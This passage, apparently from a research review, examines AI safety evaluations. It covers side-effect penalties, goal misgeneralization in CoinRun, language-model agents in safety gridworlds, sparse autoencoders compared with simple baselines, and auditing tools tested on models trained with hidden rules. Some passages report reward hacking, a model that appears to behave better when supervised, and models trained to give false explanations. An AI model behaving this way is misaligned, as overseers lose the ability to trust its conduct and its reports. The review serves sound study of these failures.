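| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Below PPO | Fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
| Build patterns, new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% of PPO's | Usually no reward at all |

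In the top three tasks, the green cells stay put unless the agent interferes, so the baseline penalises almost exactly what the test measures. Its strong results on side effects there are therefore unsurprising. AUP's advantage in those tasks was higher reward. In the task with random new cells, AUP still worked but the baseline failed.

AUP got its best result on the task that Turner and colleagues had used to tune its settings. In the main comparison, they also tested agents in the same worlds where the agents had trained. When they used more worlds, side effects tended to rise. But even when every round took place in a new world, the worst version of AUP that they tried caused fewer side effects than PPO.

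So AUP carried over to a larger toy environment, but the explanation for why it works held up less well. If random goals protect the things people care about because some of them resemble the true goal, more random goals should help. They did in the gridworlds, but in SafeLife four or eight goals did worse than one. Turner and colleagues suspect that situations that are good for one goal tend to be good for most others, so one is enough, and that the penalty happened to speed up learning of the main task. They left both ideas open, and without an explanation it's hard to predict whether AUP would work outside SafeLife, which is still a grid and counts only one kind of damage.

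### The agent that ran past the coin

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game, to test whether agents can handle levels they have not seen before. The agent starts at the far left and the coin is at the far right, with enemies and obstacles in between. The designers kept the game simple so that existing programs could come close to mastering it. But in this game "get the coin" and "run to the right" describe the same behaviour, so we can't tell from even a perfect score which of the two an agent has learned.

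Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on the usual levels and then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still dodged enemies competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers then made the end wall passable. Agents reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time, which showed that they had learned to move right rather than to look for the wall.

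Placing coins randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and doing so in more levels helped further. In a replication reported in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents learned to find coins anywhere after training with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth of the level. The fix was easy to make, but the designers already knew which feature to vary because they had set up the failure themselves. The amount of variation needed also differs between games. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, and it kept heading for the corner until they spread the cheese over quite a large area.

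The CoinRun score on its own can be misleading, because an agent that runs right often hits the coin by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent on the usual levels and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.1 percent of them. A simple rule that only moves right, jumping at random, got it in 55.5 percent, so the agent could have achieved nearly all of its apparent success without seeking the coin. Their method, ACE, reached 71.7 percent. It used unrewarded images from the new levels to produce two possible interpretations of what the reward had been for, and a person picked one.

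This is a clear gain over the simple rule. But Armstrong and colleagues wrote that ACE could scale to a full solution to goal misgeneralisation, based on one game with two plausible goals. In a less tidy setting, both guesses might be wrong.

### Gridworlds with language models

Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, tested two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, as agents in five of the 2017 gridworlds. After every three rounds, each model reviewed its attempts and rewrote a list of rules for itself. It received the visible reward, plus a warning whenever the hidden performance function counted a move as unsafe. Claude's median number of warnings fell to zero in all five worlds.

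In two of the five worlds, however, simpler methods did equally well with Claude. In the boat race, where the agent should drive laps around a track, a fixed prompt with no learning already produced perfect driving. In the other, rewriting the rules from the visible reward alone was enough. Only the remaining three could therefore show whether the warnings helped. The warnings also came from the same worlds in which Gallego measured success, although Leike and colleagues had said that a solution should get no feedback on its behaviour there.

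Gallego also reports that reflecting on reward alone led to reward hacking, or collecting reward in a way that defeats its purpose. In the boat race, Claude's median hidden score fell from 20 with the fixed prompt to −10 with reflection on reward alone. But its visible reward also fell, from 10 to −5, which looks more like bad play than hacking.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted nine of the worlds into text. The prompt shows the grid as characters, identifies the one that represents the model, and lists the four possible moves. It doesn't mention goals, rewards or dangers. They first tested four models from 2025 without any training. In the absent supervisor world, GPT-5-mini averaged 28 visible points and 13 hidden ones. Çağatan and Zhao count this as exploiting the reward, but nothing indicated to the model that the tile was forbidden, so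 the short route was a sensible choice. In the boat race, instructing one model to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9 to 22, though another model reached 48 without that instruction.

In the off-switch world, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41 on hidden performance, about the maximum, because it never tried to prevent the interruption. Its written reasoning showed that it mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect. It walked onto the tile, got stuck, and concluded that it had picked the object up. A tester who looked only at the score would have recorded a pass, and a pencil-and-paper analysis would probably have missed this behavior too.

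Çağatan and Zhao then trained four smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training), on the visible reward in four of the worlds. The training method samples several attempts and reinforces the better ones. In the boat race, the 7B and 14B models learned to step on and off one rewarded tile, and ended with about 22 visible points and a hidden score near zero. In the absent supervisor world, the two scores diverged at every model size. Giving the models finer-grained feedback, prompts that encouraged exploration or a longer memory of past moves didn't change this. Training did work in a world where the visible and hidden scores are the same and the agent has to cope with a changed map.

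Çağatan and Zhao blame a lack of exploration, since a model that finds the short route early never tries the safe one. That may not explain the largest model's behavior in the absent supervisor world. The 14B model averaged about 25 hidden points and 40 visible ones, but any round that crosses the tile has a hidden score of at most 17, so the model must have taken the long route some of the time. Both averages fit a model that takes the long route in about two-thirds of supervised rounds and always takes the short one when the supervisor is absent. If so, the model had begun to behave better when supervised, which is the failure this world was designed to reveal. In two of three runs, the 7B model averaged about 10 hidden points and 25 visible ones, which fits taking the short route nearly always, with some failed rounds. The 14B run stopped before training had settled, so its figures are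 provisional.

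## When have simple baselines matched sparse autoencoders?

Nobody knows which concepts a language model uses, so researchers can't check its internals against rules they wrote, as they can with an agent's behaviour in a gridworld. For several years they therefore judged sparse autoencoders (SAEs) mostly by how well the SAEs rebuilt a model's activations and how readable their features looked. From 2025 on, several groups compared SAEs with simpler methods on tasks with a definite right answer, and the simpler methods usually did at least as well.

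### How an SAE learns its features

The case for SAEs rests on the superposition hypothesis. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, computes 2,304 activations per token at each layer but presumably represents far more than 2,304 concepts. According to the hypothesis, the model represents each concept as its own direction in activation space, with more directions than dimensions. The directions then overlap slightly, which does little harm as long as only a few concepts are active at once. But a single activation contributes to many concepts, so it has no clear meaning by itself.

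An SAE tries to recover the directions. Its encoder turns an activation list $h$ into feature strengths $z$, and its decoder rebuilds the list from them:

$$z=\sigma(Wh+c),\qquad \hat h=b+Dz.$$

Each row of $W$ detects one feature, and $\sigma$ sets weak responses to zero. The columns of $D$ are the features' directions. Training starts from random weights and adjusts both halves to lower the rebuilding error plus a penalty on using many features at once. In the standard version, the penalty is proportional to the sum of the feature strengths. Some newer designs penalise the number of active features instead, and a design called TopK keeps only the $k$ strongest. An SAE for Gemma-2-2B might have 73,728 features, with about 160 active on a given token.

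This training uses no labels. Afterwards, another language model usually reads the texts on which a feature is most active and writes a short description, such as "terms related to measurements and quantities".

Safety researchers hoped to use such features to build detectors and to steer models. A detector built from a few meaningful features should ignore accidental patterns in its training data and so keep working on new data. To steer a model, a researcher can turn up one feature while the model runs. Anthropic did this with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and got a chatbot that worked the bridge into its answers. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), first posted online in 2024, Anthropic's researchers also hoped that interpretability could become a "test set for safety", a way to check whether a model that looks safe in training will be safe in use. They were encouraged that features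 learned only from text also responded to images, and that a feature for security vulnerabilities responded both to discussions of them and to vulnerable code. They warned readers not to infer too much from either result.

### Adding SAE probes to a toolkit

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAE features help with detection. They used 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page. For each dataset, they found the SAE features whose average strength differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, kept the top 16 or 128, and trained a logistic regression on those. The competing methods used the raw activations of the same model, Gemma-2-9B.

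Anyone who tries enough SAEs and picks the best one on the test data will find a winner by luck. The researchers avoided this with a "quiver of arrows" design. They took five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and a small neural network, picked the one with the highest AUROC on validation data, and only then checked its score on the test data. They then added SAE probes to the options and repeated the procedure. The change in the test score measures how much SAE probes help a practitioner who already has the other methods.

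With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. This is not very surprising, since the rebuilt activations can't contain more information than the originals. SAEs had a better chance where data was poor, because a ready-made concept might more than make up for the lost information. So the researchers made the task harder in four ways.

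| Difficulty | What changed | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | Between 2 and 1,024 training examples | Quiver with and without SAE probes |
| Class imbalance | Between 5 and 95 percent of examples positive | Quiver with and without SAE probes |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression |
| Covariate shift | Test texts of a new kind, on 8 datasets | One SAE probe against logistic regression |

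The quiver requires trustworthy validation data, which is not available in the last two conditions. In the first three, SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement at any setting. Under covariate shift, where their advocates had expected them to help most, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression.

One sparse autoencoder feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but its score fell to 0.64 on French translations of the same sentences. Although the feature was readable and its description, "mentions of living rooms", was reasonable, it didn't respond to the French phrase, and no test in English would have revealed that.

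Earlier work at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues reproduced a similar advantage, then mostly explained it away. Their SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2 percent of datasets when they used only the last token of each text, and on 19.6 percent when they used each feature's highest strength anywhere in the text. The baseline was still using one token, and when it was also allowed to weigh all the tokens, the SAE win rate dropped to 8.7 percent. More than half of the apparent wins had therefore come from reading the whole text. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* that SAE features beat raw activations and word counts on safety-related classification. Kantamneni and colleagues raise the same doubt about this result, because the SAE probes used many tokens while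 the probes on raw activations used one.

Kantamneni and colleagues concede that even a perfect set of features might help only a little with detection. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) makes it possible to check this because it uses artificial activations whose true features are known. Linear probes trained on labels detected these features with an average F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE reached about 0.88 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). An SAE that had found the true features would have scored 1, so the shortfall here comes from what current SAEs learn, not from the task. However, the probes were trained on a very large number of labelled examples, which is rarely possible in real safety work.

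### A task that linear probes had already solved

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a study of a single safety task, detecting harmful intent in requests to a chatbot. They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from other datasets, including new jailbreaks (wordings meant to get a harmful request past the model's refusals). They also included harmless requests that contain harmful text, such as one to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. A linear probe on the activations had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the new data.

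That leaves a headroom of 0.001, so no SAE probe could have won by a noticeable margin. A tie would have told us almost nothing, but the SAE probes lost, and failing an easy test is informative. Probes that used a single feature could not fit the training data. With about 20 features, they fitted it and did nearly perfectly on fresh examples of the same kind, but they were distinctly worse on the new kinds, the opposite of what the team had predicted. The researchers also trained linear probes on the SAE's rebuilt activations. These lost less than 0.002 of AUROC on familiar data and 0.048 on new data. The SAE's reconstruction had lost information that only mattered once the data changed, and a test on familiar data would not have revealed this.

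The near-perfect score is much weaker evidence for linear probes. It shows these probes can handle these jailbreaks, but the probes Wang, Wei and colleagues examined also did very well on familiar requests and then failed on new ones.

Another point in the SAEs' favour is that they exposed a flaw in the dataset. While inspecting SAE features, the DeepMind team found one that responded to question marks and separated harmful from harmless examples very well. Every harmful example was an instruction, so all the questions were in the harmless data. The team removed this and similar giveaways before the main experiment. This presumably helped the linear probe as well, so part of its success may be due to the SAEs.

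Smith and colleagues wrote that they had become less sure what the result meant. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would have the same trouble. The SAE may also have missed some of the concepts. Or it may represent accidental patterns as cleanly as real ones, so that limiting a probe to a few features wouldn't favor the real ones. They considered the result too weak to justify changing course by itself, but together with negative results from other groups, it led them to give basic SAE research a lower priority.

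### Steering with a feature or with a sentence

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared methods for detecting and for steering on 500 concepts, which they took from existing descriptions of SAE features. To steer with an SAE, they added the feature's direction to the activations while the model answered an ordinary instruction. The rival methods included fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples that contain the concept, and prompting, which means telling the model to include it. A language model then rated each answer from 0 to 2 on three points: whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$,

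$$\frac{3}{1/r_1+1/r_2+1/r_3},$$

so a zero on any of them gives zero overall. An answer that is all about the Golden Gate Bridge but ignores the question earns nothing.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA, a cheap variant) | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
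| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |
| SAE feature, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The detection scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because another language model wrote the texts and a method based on word counts could exploit its habits well enough to score within 0.028 of the best method. The SAE's poor result was also partly due to its feature descriptions. When Wu and colleagues ignored the descriptions and picked the feature that best separated the training examples, the SAE's AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, about level with word counts. Evidently, many features had misleading descriptions or were less related to the concept than some other feature was.

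Better selection of this kind did not help with steering. A feature that responds to a concept in the input may not produce that concept in the output. Similarly, the linear probe was second best at detection but nearly the worst at steering. Later work therefore chose features by their effect on the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) reports that, with this change, SAEs beat the other activation-editing methods at one layer of Gemma-2-9B and reached 90.7 percent of the best one's score at another. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) used a related selection rule and raised the average steering score on Gemma-2-2B from 0.133 to 0.328.

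In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched sparse autoencoder (SAE) features to the tags people had put on their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and dropped features with little effect on the output. The SAEs then steered nearly as well as LoRA, though still not as well as prompting. The procedure keeps only the 50 best matches between features and tags, so it favours concepts for which the SAE has a good feature. Somebody who needs to control a particular behaviour can't choose the concept that way. Still, SAE features can clearly steer better than they did in the original tests.

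Jørgensen and Hansen also suggest that prompting is an unfair comparison, since developers train chat models to follow instructions. That doesn't matter to a user who only wants poems about baseball, but it might matter in safety work. Jailbreaks can get a model to ignore its instructions, and a method that acts on the activations could still work then, though AxBench doesn't test this.

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) applies SAE features to jailbreaks, and its method improved a model's defences even against an unfamiliar kind of attack. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026) repeated the feature selection on the same model and tested the 25 selected features in two groups. The 21 that mostly track a token's position in the text produced the improvement, while the four that respond to content left the model about as vulnerable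 as before. As with attainable utility preservation in SafeLife, the method worked, but apparently not for the expected reason, so it is hard to predict whether it will work against other attacks.

### SAEs with random parts

A more basic check is to see how well an SAE would score if part of it had learned nothing. An earlier version of this check, from before SAEs, appears in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), where Adebayo and colleagues tested methods that highlight the pixels behind an image classifier's decision. They replaced the classifier's trained weights with random ones and found that some methods still produced much the same pictures, so those pictures could hardly be explaining what the classifier had learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap and colleagues similarly trained SAEs on language models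 with random weights, which have learned no concepts, and still got features that the usual automated scoring rated as interpretable.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model unchanged and introduced randomness into the SAE instead. They first ran a test in a toy environment where they knew the right answer. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made artificial activations by adding about 20 of them at a time, with varying strengths. They then trained four SAE designs on these activations, giving each the correct number of total and active features.

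The usual measure of success is explained variance,

$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\mathbb{E}h\rVert^2},$$

which is 1 for perfect rebuilding and 0 for always answering with the average. To see whether an SAE had found the true features, the researchers compared each true direction with the closest one in the SAE, using cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones).

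When all 3,200 features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67 percent of the variance but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, matched only 3 of them with a similarity above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9 percent of the features. In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance in that version, but TopK found 43 percent of the features and the other three found 7 to 9 percent.

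The figure of 7 to 9 percent makes the SAEs look worse than they were, since they found almost exclusively the most common features. In the distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common share $f$ of the features accounts for a share $1-10^{-4.3f}$ of all feature activity. That is 50 percent for $f=0.07$ and 59 percent for $f=0.09$, so these SAEs may have found the features behind more than half of the activity. TopK's 43 percent would cover nearly 99 percent. That would be good enough for many purposes, but safety researchers often look for rare behaviour, and the SAEs missed the rare features. This mitigating factor also doesn't apply to the version with equally common features, where the SAEs failed almost completely despite a respectable explained variance.

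Explained variance alone is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the right features. On real activations nobody knows the right features, so Korznikov and colleagues turned to three kinds of partly random SAE:

- The decoder's directions are random and stay fixed, while the encoder learns.
- The directions may move, but only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 to their random starting points.
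- The encoder's detectors are random and stay fixed, while the decoder and the detection thresholds learn.

They trained these and ordinary SAEs on the same 500 million tokens. The results below are for BatchTopK at the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. Detection is how accurately one feature identifies a concept, where guessing gives 0.50. The editing test copies feature strengths from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French.

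| SAE | Explained variance | Detection | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Directions near their random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random detectors | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

They also measured how well a language model could use a feature's description to predict which texts would activate the feature. The fully trained SAE scored 0.90, and the SAE whose directions stayed near their random starting values scored 0.88.

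Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs. No single baseline matches them on every measure, and the summary figures use the best baseline for each one. The paper's significance tests, which cover several SAE designs and layers with three training runs each, favour the fully trained SAE in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 on detection and 20 of 30 on editing.

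The baselines are also less random than they sound. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given concept. A direction that must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting point can still reach a similarity of 0.6 to that concept, which leaves a lot of room for learning. A stricter limit of 0.95 allows only about 0.31, though editing still scored 0.68 under it. The detection and description scores depend only on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. The encoder can still learn when the decoder is frozen, so the fairest control for those two scores is the SAE with random detectors. It did clearly worse, with only about 30 percent of its features having a description score above 0.7.

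Even so, the fully trained SAE's detection score of 0.72 should be compared with the 0.64 that random detectors reach, not with the 0.50 expected from guessing. Random detectors gain 0.14 over guessing, more than 60 percent of the trained SAE's gain of 0.22. An SAE with 73,728 features will contain some that line up with almost any concept by chance, and the test picks the best one. Results on language inference should likewise have been compared with those of a program that never saw the premise.

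In some of the editing results, the baselines probably matched the fully trained SAEs because no SAE could edit facts well. At a later layer of Gemma-2-2B and in the middle of Llama-3-8B, the fully trained SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53 and the baselines between 0.48 and 0.52. The score averages two parts, one for changing the target fact and one for leaving other facts alone. An edit that does nothing fails the first part and gets full marks on the second, so it should score about 0.5.

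TopK did very well on artificial data but had no such advantage on real activations, where its partly random versions again scored close to the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues infer that its earlier success was a product of the simplified setup. They may be right, and this would then be a clear case of a toy result failing to carry over. But they base the inference on the same scores that they argue can't distinguish good features from bad ones, so TopK might be finding real features that don't raise its scores. They describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

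Newer SAE designs might do better, but this is hard to establish with the available tests. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found a slight upward trend that was not statistically significant. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six measures from SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests. At some settings, an SAE's scores on two of the six fell the longer it trained. On one of these two, at a common setting, the average score was 0.094, and a difference between two SAEs had to reach 0.083 to be reliable. Chanin also trained four close variants of one design three times each. On many measures, a different variant scored highest in each of the three rounds. The most reliable measure used the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues, but even it had trouble separating close variants.

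### Finding concepts that nobody has named

In all the detection and steering tests, the researcher starts with a concept and asks the SAE to find or produce it. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that SAEs are the wrong tool for this, because a researcher who already knows the concept can collect examples and train a probe, or just write a prompt. SAEs should be most useful for discovering unknown concepts, such as which ones predict that readers will click on a headline, or what a model represents while it adds two numbers. A linear probe can't be trained to answer such questions without labels. A safety tester who suspects that something is wrong with a model, but doesn't know what, faces the same problem.

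The question-mark feature at DeepMind is a small success of this kind. Kantamneni and colleagues had another with a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT. A feature that responds mostly to punctuation could tell the two apart with an AUROC of 0.82, which led them to notice that the AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space. They later found that they could have learned this without an SAE, because an ordinary logistic regression probe, run over 2.8 million tokens of other text, also responded most at punctuation. They note, however, that a probe combines everything that separates the classes, while an SAE splits it into several features that a person can check one by one.

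They also found an SAE feature for ungrammatical sentences that disagreed with many labels in a well-known grammar dataset, often correctly. A majority vote of three language models rejected 25 percent of the labels. The feature was about as accurate as logistic regression overall, but considerably more accurate on the sentences with rejected labels. This second comparison favours the feature, because logistic regression had learned from the faulty labels and was scored exactly where they were wrong. It still suggests a real use for SAEs, since one trained without labels can't pick up a labeller's mistakes.

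Bad features also do less damage in discovery than in monitoring. The partly random SAEs show that a readable description doesn't prove that the model uses the concept. But if a feature suggests that only the harmless examples contain questions, anyone can check by counting the question marks, and a false lead wastes an afternoon. A monitor built on a bad feature would miss harmful requests without anyone noticing. The case for discovery mostly lacks the kind of comparison with simple baselines that has been done for detection. A fair test would hide several patterns in a dataset, give one group an SAE and another group only the texts and a good language model, and count how many patterns each group finds in the same time.

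## Could the tester have got the answer without looking inside the model?

Suppose a bank's language model approves or refuses loans, and an interpretability tool identifies the applicant's postcode as the deciding factor. If the model also correctly answers "because of the postcode" when asked, the tester didn't need the tool. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the elicitation confounder in *Pando*. Even a high-scoring white-box tool adds nothing if ordinary questioning already reveals the model's hidden rule.

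Asking the model is the simple baseline for a tool that is supposed to uncover what the model is doing, as a word counter or a linear probe was for a detector.

### A limit on what a tool can add

Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much a white-box tool can improve predictions of a model's behaviour. Let $D$ be the questions and answers the tester already has, $V$ any explanation the model has given in words, and $W$ the output of the tool. $X$ is a new input, and $Y$ is the model's yes-or-no decision on it. Imagine two ideal predictors of $Y$, each as accurate as its information allows. One sees $D$, $V$ and $X$ and is right with probability $A_0$. The other sees $W$ as well and is right with probability $A_W$. The proposition puts the tool's gain between two limits:

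$$0\le A_W-A_0\le\sqrt{\frac{I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)}{2}}.$$

The conditional mutual information $I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)$ measures how much $W$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$, on average, for someone who already has $D$, $V$ and $X$. It is expressed in nats, and a fair coin toss has about 0.69 nats of uncertainty.

The gain can't be negative because a predictor can ignore $W$. It also has an upper limit. The best predictor always picks the likelier answer, so its accuracy depends on how far the probability of "yes" is from one half. The tool can raise accuracy only by shifting that probability, and Pinsker's inequality limits the average shift in terms of the mutual information.

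If the model's explanation states its whole rule, the tester can work out $Y$ from $V$ and $X$, so $I$ is zero and no tool can help. The limit is loose when $I$ is above zero. It allows a gain of 5 percentage points once $I$ reaches 0.005 nats, which is less than 1 percent of the uncertainty in a coin toss.

The limit also applies only to the best possible predictor. A real tester may overlook something in the transcript that a tool would reveal, so a tool can be useful even when $I$ is zero.

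### Models trained on hidden rules

Zhong and colleagues measured what tools add by building models in which they controlled how much questioning could reveal. Each model makes a yes-or-no decision from ten named facts. In one of three scenarios, the model uses facts such as the level of oversight, whether logging is on and the estimated risk to decide whether there is a policy violation. The other two scenarios are about buying a car and choosing a film.

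The hidden rule is a randomly drawn decision tree, a set of nested checks. A tree of depth 1 checks one fact, and a tree of depth 4 checks four facts in 15 places. For each tree, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma-2-2B on 100,000 examples and kept it only if it followed the rule more than 95 percent of the time. A third of the models also learned to state the true reason after each decision, a third learned to give a confident false reason based on facts the rule never uses, and the rest learned to give only the decision. There were 20 models for each combination of depth, scenario and type of explanation, for a total of 720.

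The tester was a language model, GPT-5.1. It received ten of a model's decisions and at most one extra source of information, and wrote its best guess at the rule. GPT-4.1 then applied that guess to 90 new cases.

For one extra source, the researchers asked the model for its reasons by starting its reply with "yes, because" or "no, because" and letting it continue. The others were white-box tools. Gradients show how much a small change to each input word would shift the model's preference for "yes" over "no", and relevance patching refines the same idea. The logit lens turns activations from intermediate layers into the words the model would produce if it stopped there. Circuit tracing maps the features through which the input affects the output. The table gives accuracy on the new cases in percent.

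| Information besides the ten decisions | True explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Asking the model | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 75.8 | 77.9 | 77.6 |
| SAE features | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 72.8 | 74.6 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7 | 73.3 | 75.5 |

When the models' explanations were true, relevance patching improved the tester's result by 6.4 points and asking the models improved it by 8.8. A researcher who tested only these models and never asked them anything would not have learned that asking worked better. But asking made the tester slightly worse when the explanations were false, while relevance patching did about equally well in all three columns. That stability is valuable because an auditor seldom knows beforehand whether a model is honest about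 its reasons. With SAEs, the logit lens and circuit tracing, results were close to or below the result with no tool.

Only the tester that asked the model saw any explanations. The figures therefore compare asking with looking inside. They don't measure what relevance patching would add for a tester who had already asked, which is the gain the proposition limits.

Zhong and colleagues also ran a black-box program that makes better use of the same ten decisions. It generates 200,000 random decision trees, discards any that contradict one of the ten decisions, and predicts by a vote among the rest. It scored 77.1 percent on models without explanations. On models with false explanations it scored 78.5 percent, compared with 78.7 for relevance patching. So when the explanations were false, nearly all of relevance patching's advantage over GPT-5.1 alone was available without looking inside the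 model. The program does have an unfair advantage, because it is built to assume that the rule is a small decision tree, which a real auditor wouldn't know. Relevance patching was also better at identifying which facts mattered, with an F1 of 0.78 against 0.68 in the models without explanations.

### Rules that were too easy or too hard

The averages hide a large effect of difficulty. These are the accuracies by depth for the models without explanations.

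| Information besides the ten decisions | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4 | 83.9 | 64.5 | 57.2 |
| Asking the model | 97.0 | 87.1 | 64.2 | 57.3 |
| Relevance patching | 96.6 | 90.4 | 70.9 | 60.8 |
| SAE features | 94.1 | 81.3 | 65.9 | 58.0 |
| Logit lens | 94.6 | 82.8 | 64.6 | 56.6 |
| Circuit tracing | 92.3 | 79.2 | 65.0 | 57.2 |

The best and worst methods are less than 5 points apart at depth 1, 11 points apart at depth 2, and about 4 points apart at depth 4. Item response theory predicts such small gaps when items are too easy or too hard. Every tool would have appeared to work on a benchmark with only one-fact rules, and hardly any would have appeared to work on one with only four-fact rules. At depth 4, even a program that copies the decision from the most similar of the ten observed cases scored 59.0, more than every method in the table except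 relevance patching.

At depth 4, ten decisions are too few to determine 15 checks and their thresholds, so a tester can know which facts matter and still predict badly. When Zhong and colleagues scored only the choice of facts, the tester with relevance patching outscored the tester without a tool by 6 points of F1 (on a scale of 0 to 100) at depth 1 and by 23 points at depth 4. The tool provided real information that the accuracy score could not capture.

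The number of decisions the tester sees matters in a similar way. When the tester saw three decisions instead of ten, relevance patching led by about 10 points of accuracy if explanations were absent or false. The lead narrowed as the tester saw more decisions. Tools are therefore most valuable when the tester can ask few questions, and a test that allows unlimited questions will make them look useless.

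### What the tools responded to

To find out why most tools added so little, Zhong and colleagues studied the importance score that each tool gives to each fact in 80 of the car-buying models. The score might vary for several reasons. Some facts, such as the brand, may score high in every model. Some values, such as BMW, may score higher than others. Or a fact may score high because the model's hidden rule uses it, which is what the tester wants to know. The researchers measured how much of the variance each reason explained.

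For relevance patching, the identity of the fact explained 3 percent of the variance, and whether the rule used the fact explained a further 56 percent. For the logit lens, identity explained 47 percent and use explained a further 2 percent. For one way of ranking SAE features, the figures were 33 percent and less than 1 percent. For example, a feature for car brands was active because the text mentioned a BMW, whether or not the brand affected the decision.

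The comparison is somewhat unfair to SAEs. Their scores count only features whose written descriptions mention the fact, and one version picked features whose descriptions almost never mentioned any of the ten facts. A good feature can therefore score badly because its description is poor, as in the AxBench detection results.

Using the tools better did not change much either. The researchers had an AI agent spend about 25 hours trying 78 ways to combine and present the tools' outputs. The best one beat relevance patching by only 1 to 2 points, mostly within the margin of error.

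Pando uses a model with 2 billion parameters, trained to follow invented rules on inputs with clearly labelled facts. The tester sees ten random cases, whereas a real auditor could choose informative ones. Zhong and colleagues argue that failure in such a favourable setting is a bad sign for real audits. This is reasonable if planted rules are at least as easy to find as natural ones. However, the SAEs were trained on the original Gemma, so retraining the model may have put them at a disadvantage.

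### Describing activations in words

A newer kind of tool doesn't use features or scores. The tester feeds a model's activations to a second language model, called a verbalizer, which describes them in ordinary English or answers questions about them. This is convenient, but the verbalizer can also answer many questions from its own knowledge. If it receives activations from a sentence about the United States and answers "dollar" to a question about currency, it may have read that answer from the activations, or it may have read only the country and supplied the currency from its own knowledge.

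Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether verbalizers report privileged information, which a tester can get from a model's internal state but not by prompting it. They tested two methods on six tasks from earlier work on verbalizers, such as naming a country's currency, an athlete's sport or a star's constellation. Patchscopes inserts one activation into a copy of the model that has had no further training, while the copy completes a prompt. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the verbalizer to answer questions about activations and gives it the activations for the whole input.

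The simple baseline was the same language model with no activations. It got the original text and the question.

| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

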